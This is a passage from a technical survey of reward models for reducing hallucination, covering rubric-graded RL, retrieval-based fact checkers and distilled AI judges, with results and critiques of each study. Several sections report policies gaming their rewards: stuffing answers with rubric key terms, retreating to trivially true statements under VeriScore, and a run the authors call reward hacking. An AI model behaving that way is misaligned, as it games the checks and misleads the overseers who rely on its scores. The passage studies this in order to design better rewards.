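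Four runs with the same 13B reward model would separate these causes: one with only the captions and rationales, one with only the answer-key and length terms, one with both, and one with neither. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. Counting each false claim would also help, because the hallucination rate is the same whether an answer contains one false claim or five.

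Sun and colleagues also used their augmented reward model to filter LLaVA's training data, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of it and fine-tuning a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the original model, and scores on the other three tests hardly changed. They suggest that filtering helped so little because fine-tuning on good examples never exposes a model to its own mistakes, and because the reward model may have been too weak even with the captions.

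### Reference answers and source passages for text

A judge of text can use privileged information in the same way, as MMHal-Bench's grader does. The grader, GPT-4, was given the object list and the reference answer but not the pictures, and its verdicts on whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's in 94% of cases. Sun and colleagues measured this on the answers of two models, which hallucinated on 84% and 61% of the questions by GPT-4's count. If people found similar rates, a grader that always reported a hallucination would have been right about 73% of the time. The rest of the agreement must come from what the reference answer and object list let GPT-4 check.

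A judge that is given a reference answer can check the date of a treaty by comparing two dates, so it doesn't have to recall the date itself. The reference should help most on questions that the judge could not have answered alone.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory used source passages in this way at a much larger scale. They used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a passage and a rubric. Each rubric lists 5 to 10 weighted criteria, with the elements and key terms that a good answer should include.

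The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, received only the question. A smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the question, the answer, the rubric and the passage, and gave points for each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the judge gives 5, 1.5 and 0, the reward is 0.65.

One benefit of splitting up the score is partial credit. The policy was trained with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. On a hard question, 32 imperfect answers might all fail a single test of correctness, but they will rarely all earn the same rubric score.

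The second benefit is that independent errors partly cancel. If the judge's error on each criterion, measured as a share of that criterion's points, has variance τ², the variance of the whole reward is

τ² / M, where M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For weights of 5, 3 and 2, M is 100/38, or about 2.6, compared with 3 for equal weights. Bhattarai and colleagues note that averaging only helps with unrelated errors. A judge that misreads the passage may get several criteria wrong at once, and averaging won't remove those errors.

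On questions kept out of training, the base model earned 26.1% of the available points. A version fine-tuned on answers from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO earned 71.7%. The GRPO-trained policy also improved on tests unrelated to the documents. Its score rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA's hardest subset. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH.

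These results are weaker evidence that hidden passages help than they appear. GPT-OSS-20B produced both the training reward and the 71.7% figure, so the policy may partly have learned habits that this judge rewards, such as packing answers with the rubric's key terms. Bhattarai and colleagues say that they can't exclude this and have not yet compared the judge with people or with other judges. The GPQA scores avoid that problem, but the base model's 25% is no better than guessing among four options, and the gain on the hardest subset is 16 more correct answers out of 198 questions. All of these results come from one training run.

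The study also has no run where the judge does not see the passage. The rubric already contains many of the passage's facts as required elements and key terms, so the passage may have added little. Removing first the passage and then the factual parts of the rubric would show how much each contributes.

It is also unclear whether the policy learned facts from the documents. The policy never reads the passage behind a score, so training can reinforce a detail only if one of the policy's 32 answers already contains it. Bhattarai and colleagues expect the policy to pick up habits, such as precise wording, justified steps and honest statements of uncertainty, more than facts.

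Reading a passage for every score also slows training. Each training step covered 64 questions with 32 answers each, so the judge had to give 2,048 verdicts, with passages of up to 50,000 characters. These calls took up most of the training time.

### Correct answers used only to make the labels

Showing the facts only to whoever labels the reward model's training data takes fewer resources. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a reward model that guides the policy as it writes an answer, without changing the policy's weights. The system, HaluSearch, generates several possible next sentences, completes the answer several times from each one, and has the reward model score the completed answers. It then uses the average score for each sentence to decide which ones to explore further.

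For training data, the team collected complete answers from such searches and had GPT-4, with the correct answer in its prompt, rate each from 1 (no hallucination risk) to 5 (very high risk). The team then trained the reward model, built on the same base model as the policy, to predict the rating without the correct answer. One version outputs only the rating, while another first writes a critique. Cheng and colleagues report that, on English and Chinese questions, HaluSearch clearly outperformed methods based on prompting or on adjusting the model's internal activity.

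Using correct answers only to label the reward model's training data removes the need for a reference answer when the reward model is in use, but it also gives up the main advantage of privileged information. Although the labels become more accurate, the reward model can't check anything more later. It does gain a better default for unfamiliar claims, like the conservative reward model that Kang and colleagues built.

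Even that benefit depends on how the developer selects the data. Cheng and colleagues balanced their training set so that each rating was equally common. Balancing helps a reward model learn what distinguishes the ratings, but its scores may need correcting afterwards. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers to unfamiliar questions are false, and a developer balances the training set so that only half are. When the reward model can't tell whether such an answer is true, it will estimate a 50% chance instead of 20%, and so score the answer too highly.

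Critiques carry an additional risk. With the correct answer in its prompt, GPT-4 can write that a painter was born in 1874, not 1878. The reward model then learns to produce that sentence without seeing the answer. This could help it retrieve facts it already has about familiar subjects, but on unfamiliar ones it may learn to state corrections confidently whether or not it has the facts. The policy in the experiment by Lin and colleagues did much the same when it imitated answers based on passages it could not see.

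### Claims that the supplied facts leave open

Sun and colleagues' approach needs facts for every prompt used in reinforcement learning, as well as for those with preference labels. An ordinary reward model learns from 10,000 labelled pairs and can then score answers to any number of new prompts without further labelling, which is one of RLHF's main savings. The augmented reward model loses this saving because it needed captions or rationales for tens of thousands more prompts. Sun and colleagues could use ones that other researchers had already paid people to write. A developer who wants to train on photographs that users upload has no such collection, and if a model writes the captions instead, its mistakes will be given to the reward model as facts.

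Even accurate captions cover only part of a picture. Suppose the policy answers that nobody is riding the motorcycle but that a red helmet hangs from the handlebars. If the captions don't mention a helmet, the augmented reward model has to judge this claim from the pixels, exactly as the ordinary one does. The crowdworkers' instructions include a similar case. One reply places a cat's front paws under its chest, and the explanation counts this as a hallucination because the paws are in front. A caption about a white cat on a black couch would not settle the matter. (As printed in the paper, the label for this example favours the reply that the explanation faults, so the workers' guidance was not perfect either.)

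The details that captions leave out may be the ones LLaVA tends to get wrong. A version of GPT-4 that could not see the images wrote LLaVA's training conversations from captions and object locations. It was unlikely to contradict the captions, but it could easily add plausible details that they did not support. Sun and colleagues name hallucinations in this synthetic data as one source of LLaVA's errors. If LLaVA learned mainly to add such details, captions of the same kind will often not help the reward model detect them.

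Training can also push errors towards claims that the facts don't cover. Suppose a policy makes 100 false claims and the captions contradict 40 of them. If training removes those 40 and changes nothing else, 60 remain. But if the reward model rewards detail and cannot check the other claims, the policy can earn more reward by making more of them, and a two-thirds increase in the remaining false claims brings the total back to 100. This would fit the flat hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, although there are other possible explanations. It also gives a reason for the heavy length penalty on detailed descriptions, where unsupported details can accumulate most easily.

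A reward model could instead treat anything the captions omit as false, but the instructions given to GPT-4 for grading MMHal-Bench show why this is difficult. In one worked example, a model's description of a dog lying near the water on a beach is marked as a hallucination because the picture contains no water. The reference answer mentions the beach, an umbrella, a rope and the sky, but does not state that there is no water. Yet the same instructions tell the grader to be cautious because reference answers may be incomplete. Depending on how strict it is, a grader will reject true details that nobody wrote down or accept invented ones. Fuller references reduce these errors. For example, a developer can have a model describe a picture several times with different prompts, merge the results, and ask people to correct them and fill the gaps.

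Video is even harder to describe completely. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) extended feedback from AI models to policies that answer questions about video. A judge that relies on a written description of a clip needs the order and timing of events as well as the objects. If the description says that a man opened a door and picked up a bag, but not which he did first, the judge can't use it to detect an answer that reverses the two.

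For text, a source passage is usually more complete than a caption, but it can also lack the facts needed to check the policy's answer. A passage about a chemical reaction, for example, may not contain a boiling point that the policy adds. In all these cases, somebody chose the facts before the policy wrote its answer and could not know which claims would need checking. A reward model that reads the answer first can search for evidence about those claims.

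## Letting the reward model search for evidence

A reward model with a search engine or a document collection can check claims that captions and reference answers leave open. Most systems of this kind follow four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, usually with a language model.
2. Retrieve documents about the claims from Wikipedia or the web.
3. Have a checker, usually another language model, decide whether the documents support each claim, contradict it or leave it open.
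4. Combine the verdicts into one reward.

FActScore grades finished models in much the same way. When the procedure serves as a training reward, the policy adapts to it, so the rule in the last step matters a great deal.

### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose a policy makes five claims about a minor composer: she was born in 1874, was born in Graz, studied in Vienna, wrote two operas, and died in 1931. The documents support the first three. One document lists three operas, which contradicts the fourth, and none mentions her death. The table compares a proportional reward, the share of claims with support, with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise.

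| Answer | Proportional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 0.60 | 0 |
| Without the operas | 0.75 | 1 |
| Only the three supported claims | 1.00 | 1 |
| Only the year of birth | 1.00 | 1 |

The proportional reward gives credit for each correction, but the all-or-nothing reward is the same whether an answer has one error or five. The all-or-nothing reward also ignores the unsupported date of death. Neither reward gives credit for stating three true facts instead of one.

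Under the proportional rule, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the share of the answer's claims already supported. An answer with 60% of its claims supported gains from adding one with a 70% chance, but an answer with all its claims supported can't gain from adding more. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each extra claim adds a chance of failing. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with thirty passes 4% of the time. Both rules therefore favour short answers, so developers need something else to keep the policy informative.

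### Two systems from 2023

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model that uses tools before it scores. Themis builds on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and has seven tools, including a calculator, a translator and Google search. It first reasons in writing about whether it needs a tool. If it does, it calls one, reads the result, and writes a rationale that combines the evidence. A final layer converts all of this into a score. Training combines the usual loss on preference pairs with next-word prediction on example tool calls and rationales, most of which GPT-4 wrote.

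Themis picked the right answer on 93.3% of 1,469 test pairs, compared with 75.6% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and training pairs. The table gives the accuracy for some of the tools.

| Tool the question needs | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Weather records | 83.5% | 100% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
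| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |

The largest gains came from tools that return a direct result. Wikipedia added less than a point, and on questions that needed a web search Themis did worse than the ordinary model. Li, Chai and colleagues blame the search questions, which came from varied sources including Reddit. When they trained a separate model for each tool, search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%.

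The team also tested whether the scores depended on what the tools returned. For a question about the weather in New York, they changed the tool's result from sunny to raining, which made "sunny" the wrong answer. Accuracy on such altered cases fell only slightly, so Themis was using the results. They then trained policies with PPO and had people compare the policies' answers to 200 prompts. People preferred the policy trained with Themis in all four areas tested, by a reported average margin of 32%.

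Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used retrieval to label preference pairs. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each text into claims, and a small model checked the claims against Wikipedia. For each pair of texts from the same prompt, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, so ten biographies gave up to 45 pairs. They then trained 7B Llama models on the pairs with DPO.

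A second version used no outside facts. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's truth score was the fraction of those answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the average number of facts per answer for Llama 2.

| Training | True, biographies | False, biographies | True, medical | False, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
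| Meta's chat model (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, claims checked in Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on the Wikipedia checks cut the share of false facts by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with Meta's chat model. Training on the consistency scores removed almost as many false facts from the biographies, but it slightly reduced the number of true facts, while the Wikipedia checks increased it. Retrieval was therefore not essential for reducing errors about well-known people. It probably helped there mainly by distinguishing true facts the model had learned only weakly from false ones, since a consistency score would give both low marks.

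Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training data and to grade the results, so they also asked people to check answers from the Llama 1 version. The checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The gain in biographies matches FActScore's estimate, while the gain in medical answers is about two-thirds of what FActScore estimated.

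### Checking answers during reinforcement learning

Tian and colleagues checked a fixed set of answers before training began. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing, so every new answer needs its own check. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built such checks into GRPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, which they taught to reason in writing before answering. They checked its answers with a faster version of VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence.

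If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B,

where B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The team added the relevance term because true statements can be beside the point. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and followed this with many correct facts about immigration law.

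The next table shows what each term contributed. The figures are averages over six sets of questions, and GPT-4o judged how often an answer beat the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
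| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, a reward for precision alone did not lead to the much shorter, less detailed answers that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn about. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the win rate suffered because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. The formula may have prevented very short answers because it adds 1 to the denominator. An answer with a single supported claim therefore scores only 0.5, while an answer with 30 claims, all supported, scores 0.97.

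The detail term is optional, and the team's main model uses only precision and relevance. Giving detail a weight of 0.1 makes riskier claims worthwhile. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, a new claim is worth adding when its chance of being supported is above 65%, compared with 73% without the detail term. The policy trained with that weight wrote more supported claims and more unsupported ones, and its win rate fell below 50%.

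Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, on pairs that differed in precision. It reached almost the same precision as their main model (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons, about 17 points fewer than the main model. Much of that gap comes from the relevance term, which the DPO pairs lacked. Online training with precision as the only reward won 43.5% of comparisons, so using online training instead of DPO accounts for about 6 of the 17 points.

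The team used VeriScore both to train these models and to grade them, although they used its original version for grading. No humans checked the results, and the team acknowledges that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that a graded factuality score is itself easy to exploit. In their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), the checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer without splitting it, alongside up to eight retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

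The team trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared several methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the most accurate of eight sampled answers;
- DPO on pairs that differed in accuracy but had similar lengths;
- GRPO with a judge that rated general quality from 0 to 10;
- GRPO with VeriScore.

The table gives the results for the 8B model. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short answers were to questions from GPQA and from PopQA, which covers individual people, places and works. AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to general requests, is one of the ten skill tests.

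| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

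Binary RAR cut the share of false claims in long answers by 39% and left the other skills almost unchanged. The quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, which suggests that accuracy had little effect on its ratings.

Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore on long answers is small for this model but larger for the 4B model (37.7% against 46.9%). The big difference is in short answers. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" full marks because it contradicts nothing. The reply contains no claims for a proportional reward to count, and the formula Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use would give it zero for precision.

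The KL penalty is why the policy still answers questions even though declining always earns full marks. The 8B run used a penalty weight β of 0.001, at which the ideal policy drops every failing answer and keeps the others in their original proportions. If the model originally answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% of the time, and declines 10% of the time, the ideal policy answers correctly 67% of the time and declines 33% of the time. If the model originally answers correctly only 1% of the time and declines 9% of the time, the ideal policy declines 90% of the time.

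Actual training shifted the model in this direction. On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and correct ones by about 2. On GPQA, wrong answers fell by 22 points and correct ones by about 5.

Biographies also became shorter, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely because the policy made about 16 fewer unsupported claims in each. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). But in a test of different KL penalties, a β of 0.001 produced brief, uninformative answers that lowered the AlpacaEval score, and a β of 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without such a collapse, so the safe value seems to vary between setups.

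The evidence for the all-or-nothing rule has two weaknesses. First, Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when any skill test fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the other skills were preserved. The VeriScore run still lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the stopping rule can't have protected every run equally. Second, they describe the VeriScore reward as the percentage of correct claims and mention no relevance term. In the ablation by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a precision reward without that term lowered win rates, so part of Binary RAR's advantage may come from being compared with a weak version of the VeriScore reward.

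Further tests supported the design. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried rewarding answers that had at least half their claims supported, rewarding the share of claims without contradictions, and using a 0 to 10 rating from the same checker. All three lowered general quality. But none required support for each separate claim, so the tests don't show whether reading the answer as a whole is necessary. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR as its reinforcement-learning baselines.

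### Checking the reasoning as well

A reward for the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning before it, as Atmakuru and Goyal found. KnowRL applies factual checks to that reasoning. In the June 2025 version, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, split the reasoning into claims and compared them with Wikipedia entries matched to each question in advance. With N as the number of supported claims, the main part of the reward is

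- 2 if the final answer is right;
- −1 + min(N/15, 1) if it is wrong.

The output earns or loses another point for its format. This version gave no credit for declining, unlike the one that Amatya and colleagues later reproduced.

The checks affect the reward only when the answer is wrong, so a right answer earns 2 points even if its reasoning is full of errors. The reward also counts supported claims without subtracting false ones. A wrong answer with 15 true claims and 10 false ones therefore earns 0, which is more than the −0.8 for a wrong answer with 3 true claims and no false ones.

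The gains from the factual term were correspondingly small. Ren and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen on outputs of its R1 model. Its score rose from 1.9% to 4.6% on SimpleQA and from 33.1 to 38.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A version trained with only initial supervised fine-tuning and a reward for format achieved most of this improvement, scoring 3.7% and 36.8. Adding the factual term to the rewards for format and correct answers raised the SimpleQA score by 0.5 points and the TruthfulQA score by 0.4.

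Adding the factual term without the initial fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score on AIME25 from 20.0% to 6.7%, a difference of only four problems. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting rewards.

### Adding checks to a preference score

Accuracy is only part of what people want from an answer. An agentic reward model keeps an ordinary preference score and adds the results of checks that it selects for each prompt. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, write the combination as

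r(x, y) = λ · r_pref(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y),

where r_pref is the preference score, each a_i is the result of one check, and λ and w_i are weights. Their system, RewardAgent, has a check for factual accuracy and another for explicit instructions such as a word limit. A language model called the router reads the prompt and selects which checks to run.

To save searches, the factual check compares two answers and investigates only the facts on which they disagree. If both say that a painter was born in Lyon but give different years, RewardAgent looks up only the year. The evidence comes from Google or from the language model's own knowledge.

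With GPT-4o mini running the steps and no search engine, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% on three tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. Surprisingly, adding Google lowered the average to 70.3%. On the questions that tested knowledge most directly, which came from JudgeBench, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant pages.

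Since stored knowledge was enough, the improvement must have come from the procedure. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single request for a score from the same model, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. The model evidently uses knowledge when asked about a specific disagreement that it doesn't use when asked for a general rating.

RewardAgent, this time using the open Llama 3 8B and a Qwen programming model, then chose preference pairs from a 7B policy's own answers. DPO on these pairs raised the policy's TriviaQA score from 54.8% to 55.3%. When the preference model alone chose the pairs, the score fell to 51.6%. The checks therefore did more to prevent a loss on this test than to add knowledge.

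A weighted sum also lets style outweigh accuracy. Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1, but the scale of a preference score depends on the model that produces it. If the preference model scores a false answer 1.5 points above a true one, a factual check worth 1 point will not reverse the order.

Another option is to make the other qualities a condition for earning points. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives an answer −1 if it fails a minimum standard for relevance, verifiability, faithfulness or format. An answer that passes earns 1 point for each correct claim, minus a small fixed penalty ε for every claim, correct or not. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being correct exceeds ε, however accurate the rest of the answer is. Unlike the proportional and all-or-nothing rules, this one rewards adding true facts to an answer that has no errors.

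### Where checking fails

Retrieval often misses the relevant document, so the reward must include a rule for claims without evidence. Suppose the retrieved documents confirm 60% of the true claims about an obscure person and contradict 60% of the false ones. A reward that requires support passes 60% of the true claims and none of the false ones. A reward that rejects only contradicted claims passes all of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. This choice carries the same risks as choosing between a reward model that defaults to "false" and one that defaults to "true".

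Binary RAR takes the second option. It also relies on up to ten web pages per prompt, which the team collected before training by searching with an existing answer to that prompt. If the policy writes about something that answer didn't cover, the pages may contain nothing that could contradict it. The final tests counted unsupported claims as errors, and the number of such claims still fell, so this weakness did not dominate the results.

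Misreading a document does more harm under an all-or-nothing rule. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, each independently, an entirely true answer with 30 claims loses on average 2% of a proportional reward but fails an all-or-nothing rule 45% of the time. A single verdict on the whole answer may produce fewer false alarms than 30 separate ones, but longer answers still give the checker more chances to make a mistake.

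Splitting an answer into claims introduces errors. From the sentence "He became director in 1950 and left two years later", a model might extract "He left two years later", which is too vague to search for. How the answer is split can also affect training. In Tian and colleagues' version without retrieval, scoring full claims instead of only the names and other entities in a text raised the accuracy of the trained policy's biographies from 69% to 84%, but made no difference for medical answers.

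Some statements, such as advice, opinions and vague generalities, can't be split into checkable claims. VeriScore leaves unverifiable material out of its count, so a policy can add it without lowering its precision. The policy can also replace a risky detail with a truism, since VeriScore counts the two equally. This happened in Chen, Asai and colleagues' VeriScore run, where the policy drifted towards broad, trivially true statements.

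Checking also takes time and computing power. The original VeriScore needs about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken about 22 days. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total, by processing claims in parallel. This required 32 graphics processors for the checker, as many as they used to update the policy. They estimated that human checking would cost $4 per answer, or about $64,000 in total. Binary RAR's single pass processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

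### What the checker still needs to be able to do

A reward model that can consult documents still needs enough capacity to recognise when a claim needs checking. With Llama 3 8B running RewardAgent, accuracy on JudgeBench was 52.9%, close to guessing. When Peng and colleagues bypassed the router, which decides whether to run a check, and always ran the factual check, accuracy rose to 73.1%. The small model could do the check but often failed to request it. GPT-4o mini was better at choosing when to check, and bypassing its router raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 70.1%.

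The checker also has to find the right passage and draw the right conclusion from it. Checking that a composer was 34 at her first premiere may require finding two dates on different pages and subtracting one from the other. A page about another person with the same name can appear to refute a true claim, and two sources may disagree. Larger models seem to handle such problems better. When Li, Chai and colleagues built Themis on a 33B model instead of a 7B one, its accuracy on questions that needed Google search rose from 64.9% to 73.7%. The larger model also stored more facts, so better reading may not explain the whole gain.

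Developers can train these skills directly. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains the checker with reinforcement learning to search for evidence and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct label earns the largest reward. The checker also earns reward for finding all the relevant evidence and leaving out irrelevant passages, because rewarding the label alone would also reward lucky guesses.

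In the two studies with the largest gains from online training, the checker was also much larger than the policy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a 70B model to check an 8B policy, and Chen, Asai and colleagues used a 32B model to check 4B and 8B policies. Neither team tested the same checker without the documents, so the gains could come from the documents, from what the larger model already knew, or from both. RewardAgent did better without a search engine than with one, so the larger model's own knowledge may well explain at least some of the gains.

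## Passing a stronger model's judgement to the reward model

RewardAgent chose better answers with GPT-4o mini's own knowledge than with Google's search results, so a capable model's judgement can be useful even without documents. The difficulty is cost, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Developers can bring a stronger model's judgement into training in four ways:

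- The stronger model scores each of the policy's answers itself, so everything it knows can affect the reward.
- It labels preference pairs before training, and a smaller reward model learns to predict the labels. The smaller model sees which answer won but not the facts behind the choice.
- It writes a critique of each answer, which the reward model reads before scoring or learns to write itself. A critique can state the relevant facts, but only for that answer.
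- It writes a rubric for each question, with the needed facts in the criteria, and a smaller judge applies it. The facts then cover every answer to the question, but only on the points that the rubric lists.

### AI labels in place of human ones

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept the standard recipe but had a language model label the preference pairs. The labeller was Google's PaLM 2 Large, and the policies and reward models came from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. For each pair, the labeller wrote out its reasoning and then answered "1" or "2". The team used the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the label, for instance 0.6 and 0.4, so the reward model also learned how close each choice was. Labellers, especially small ones, tended to favour a response because of its position, so the team had every pair labelled in both orders and averaged the results.

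People then compared the trained policies' answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each row.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels over SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels over SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from PaLM 2 XS over SFT | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2 XS over SFT | 74% | 66% |
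| Direct scores over AI labels, both from PaLM 2 XS | 60% | not tested |

AI labels worked as well as human ones on both tasks and, by Lee and colleagues' estimate, cost less than a tenth as much. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% after SFT alone.

The size of the labeller made little difference. PaLM 2 XS is no larger than the policy, yet its labels produced summaries that beat the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from PaLM 2 Large. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly suggests that the most capable models don't always give much better feedback. The tasks may explain this, since a labeller comparing two summaries is given the original post, and judging whether a reply is harmful rarely requires knowing obscure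 facts. These results are good evidence that AI labels can replace human preferences, but they hardly test whether a stronger labeller can pass on facts.

Lee and colleagues had the judge score answers directly by rating each from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. If the judge gives a 20% chance to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score before rescaling is 7.1. The same small model did better as a direct judge than as a labeller. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained reward model goes stale because it learned from the initial policy's answers, and that a general model acting as judge avoids this.

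Another explanation is that rating answers separately and comparing them directly produce different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct choice between them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI models. Direct scoring may therefore have trained the policy towards a somewhat different goal that people happened to like more.

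### Smaller reward models that copy a judge

Using a large commercial model to judge every answer can be too slow or expensive. Two projects from 2025 instead used such a model to label a dataset once, then trained a smaller reward model to reproduce those labels, which is a form of distillation.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, built a reward model for answers based on supplied material. The material was web passages for answering questions, structured data about restaurants, and BBC articles to summarise. For each prompt, they drew answers from two of 12 language models. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers for hallucination, completeness, length and, on the web questions, citation of sources. It then chose an overall winner, giving most weight to hallucination and completeness.

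A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 35,000 of these pairs agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of test pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best of ten existing reward models. People agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 sampled pairs. If the reward model and people disagree with o3-mini independently, the reward model would agree with people on about 71% of pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because both are likely to disagree with o3-mini mostly on close calls.

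Zhang, Song and colleagues then sampled 16 answers per prompt from a policy, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on those answers. For a 7B Mistral model, the new policy's answer beat the old policy's in 69.2% of comparisons judged by the reward model, 68.4% judged by o3-mini, and 66.0% judged by people. The three figures are close, but a single round of this training puts little pressure on the reward model, and people judged only 150 pairs.

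Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a policy that answers questions by repeatedly searching and reasoning about the results. They wanted to reward reasoning that used what a search had returned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples for this faithfulness, and a 14B Qwen model trained on most of them agreed with Claude's labels on 89.9% of the rest. One of the researchers also labelled 100 test examples by hand. The Qwen model agreed with 91% of those labels, and Claude agreed with 85%.

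Six examples are too few to show that the student surpassed its teacher, though in principle a student can. If the teacher makes random mistakes, a student trained on thousands of its verdicts can learn the teacher's usual judgement and ignore many of the mistakes. It can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently, because nothing in the training data distinguishes that mistake from correct judgement.

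The team added the student's verdict, with a weight of 0.05, to a reward for exactly correct answers. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The policy trained with the correctness reward alone for one epoch before the team phased in the faithfulness reward. In a run that used both rewards from the start, faithfulness reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The same student model supplied the reward and graded faithfulness, so the accuracy figures are more reliable than the faithfulness scores.

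### Why facts do not travel with the labels

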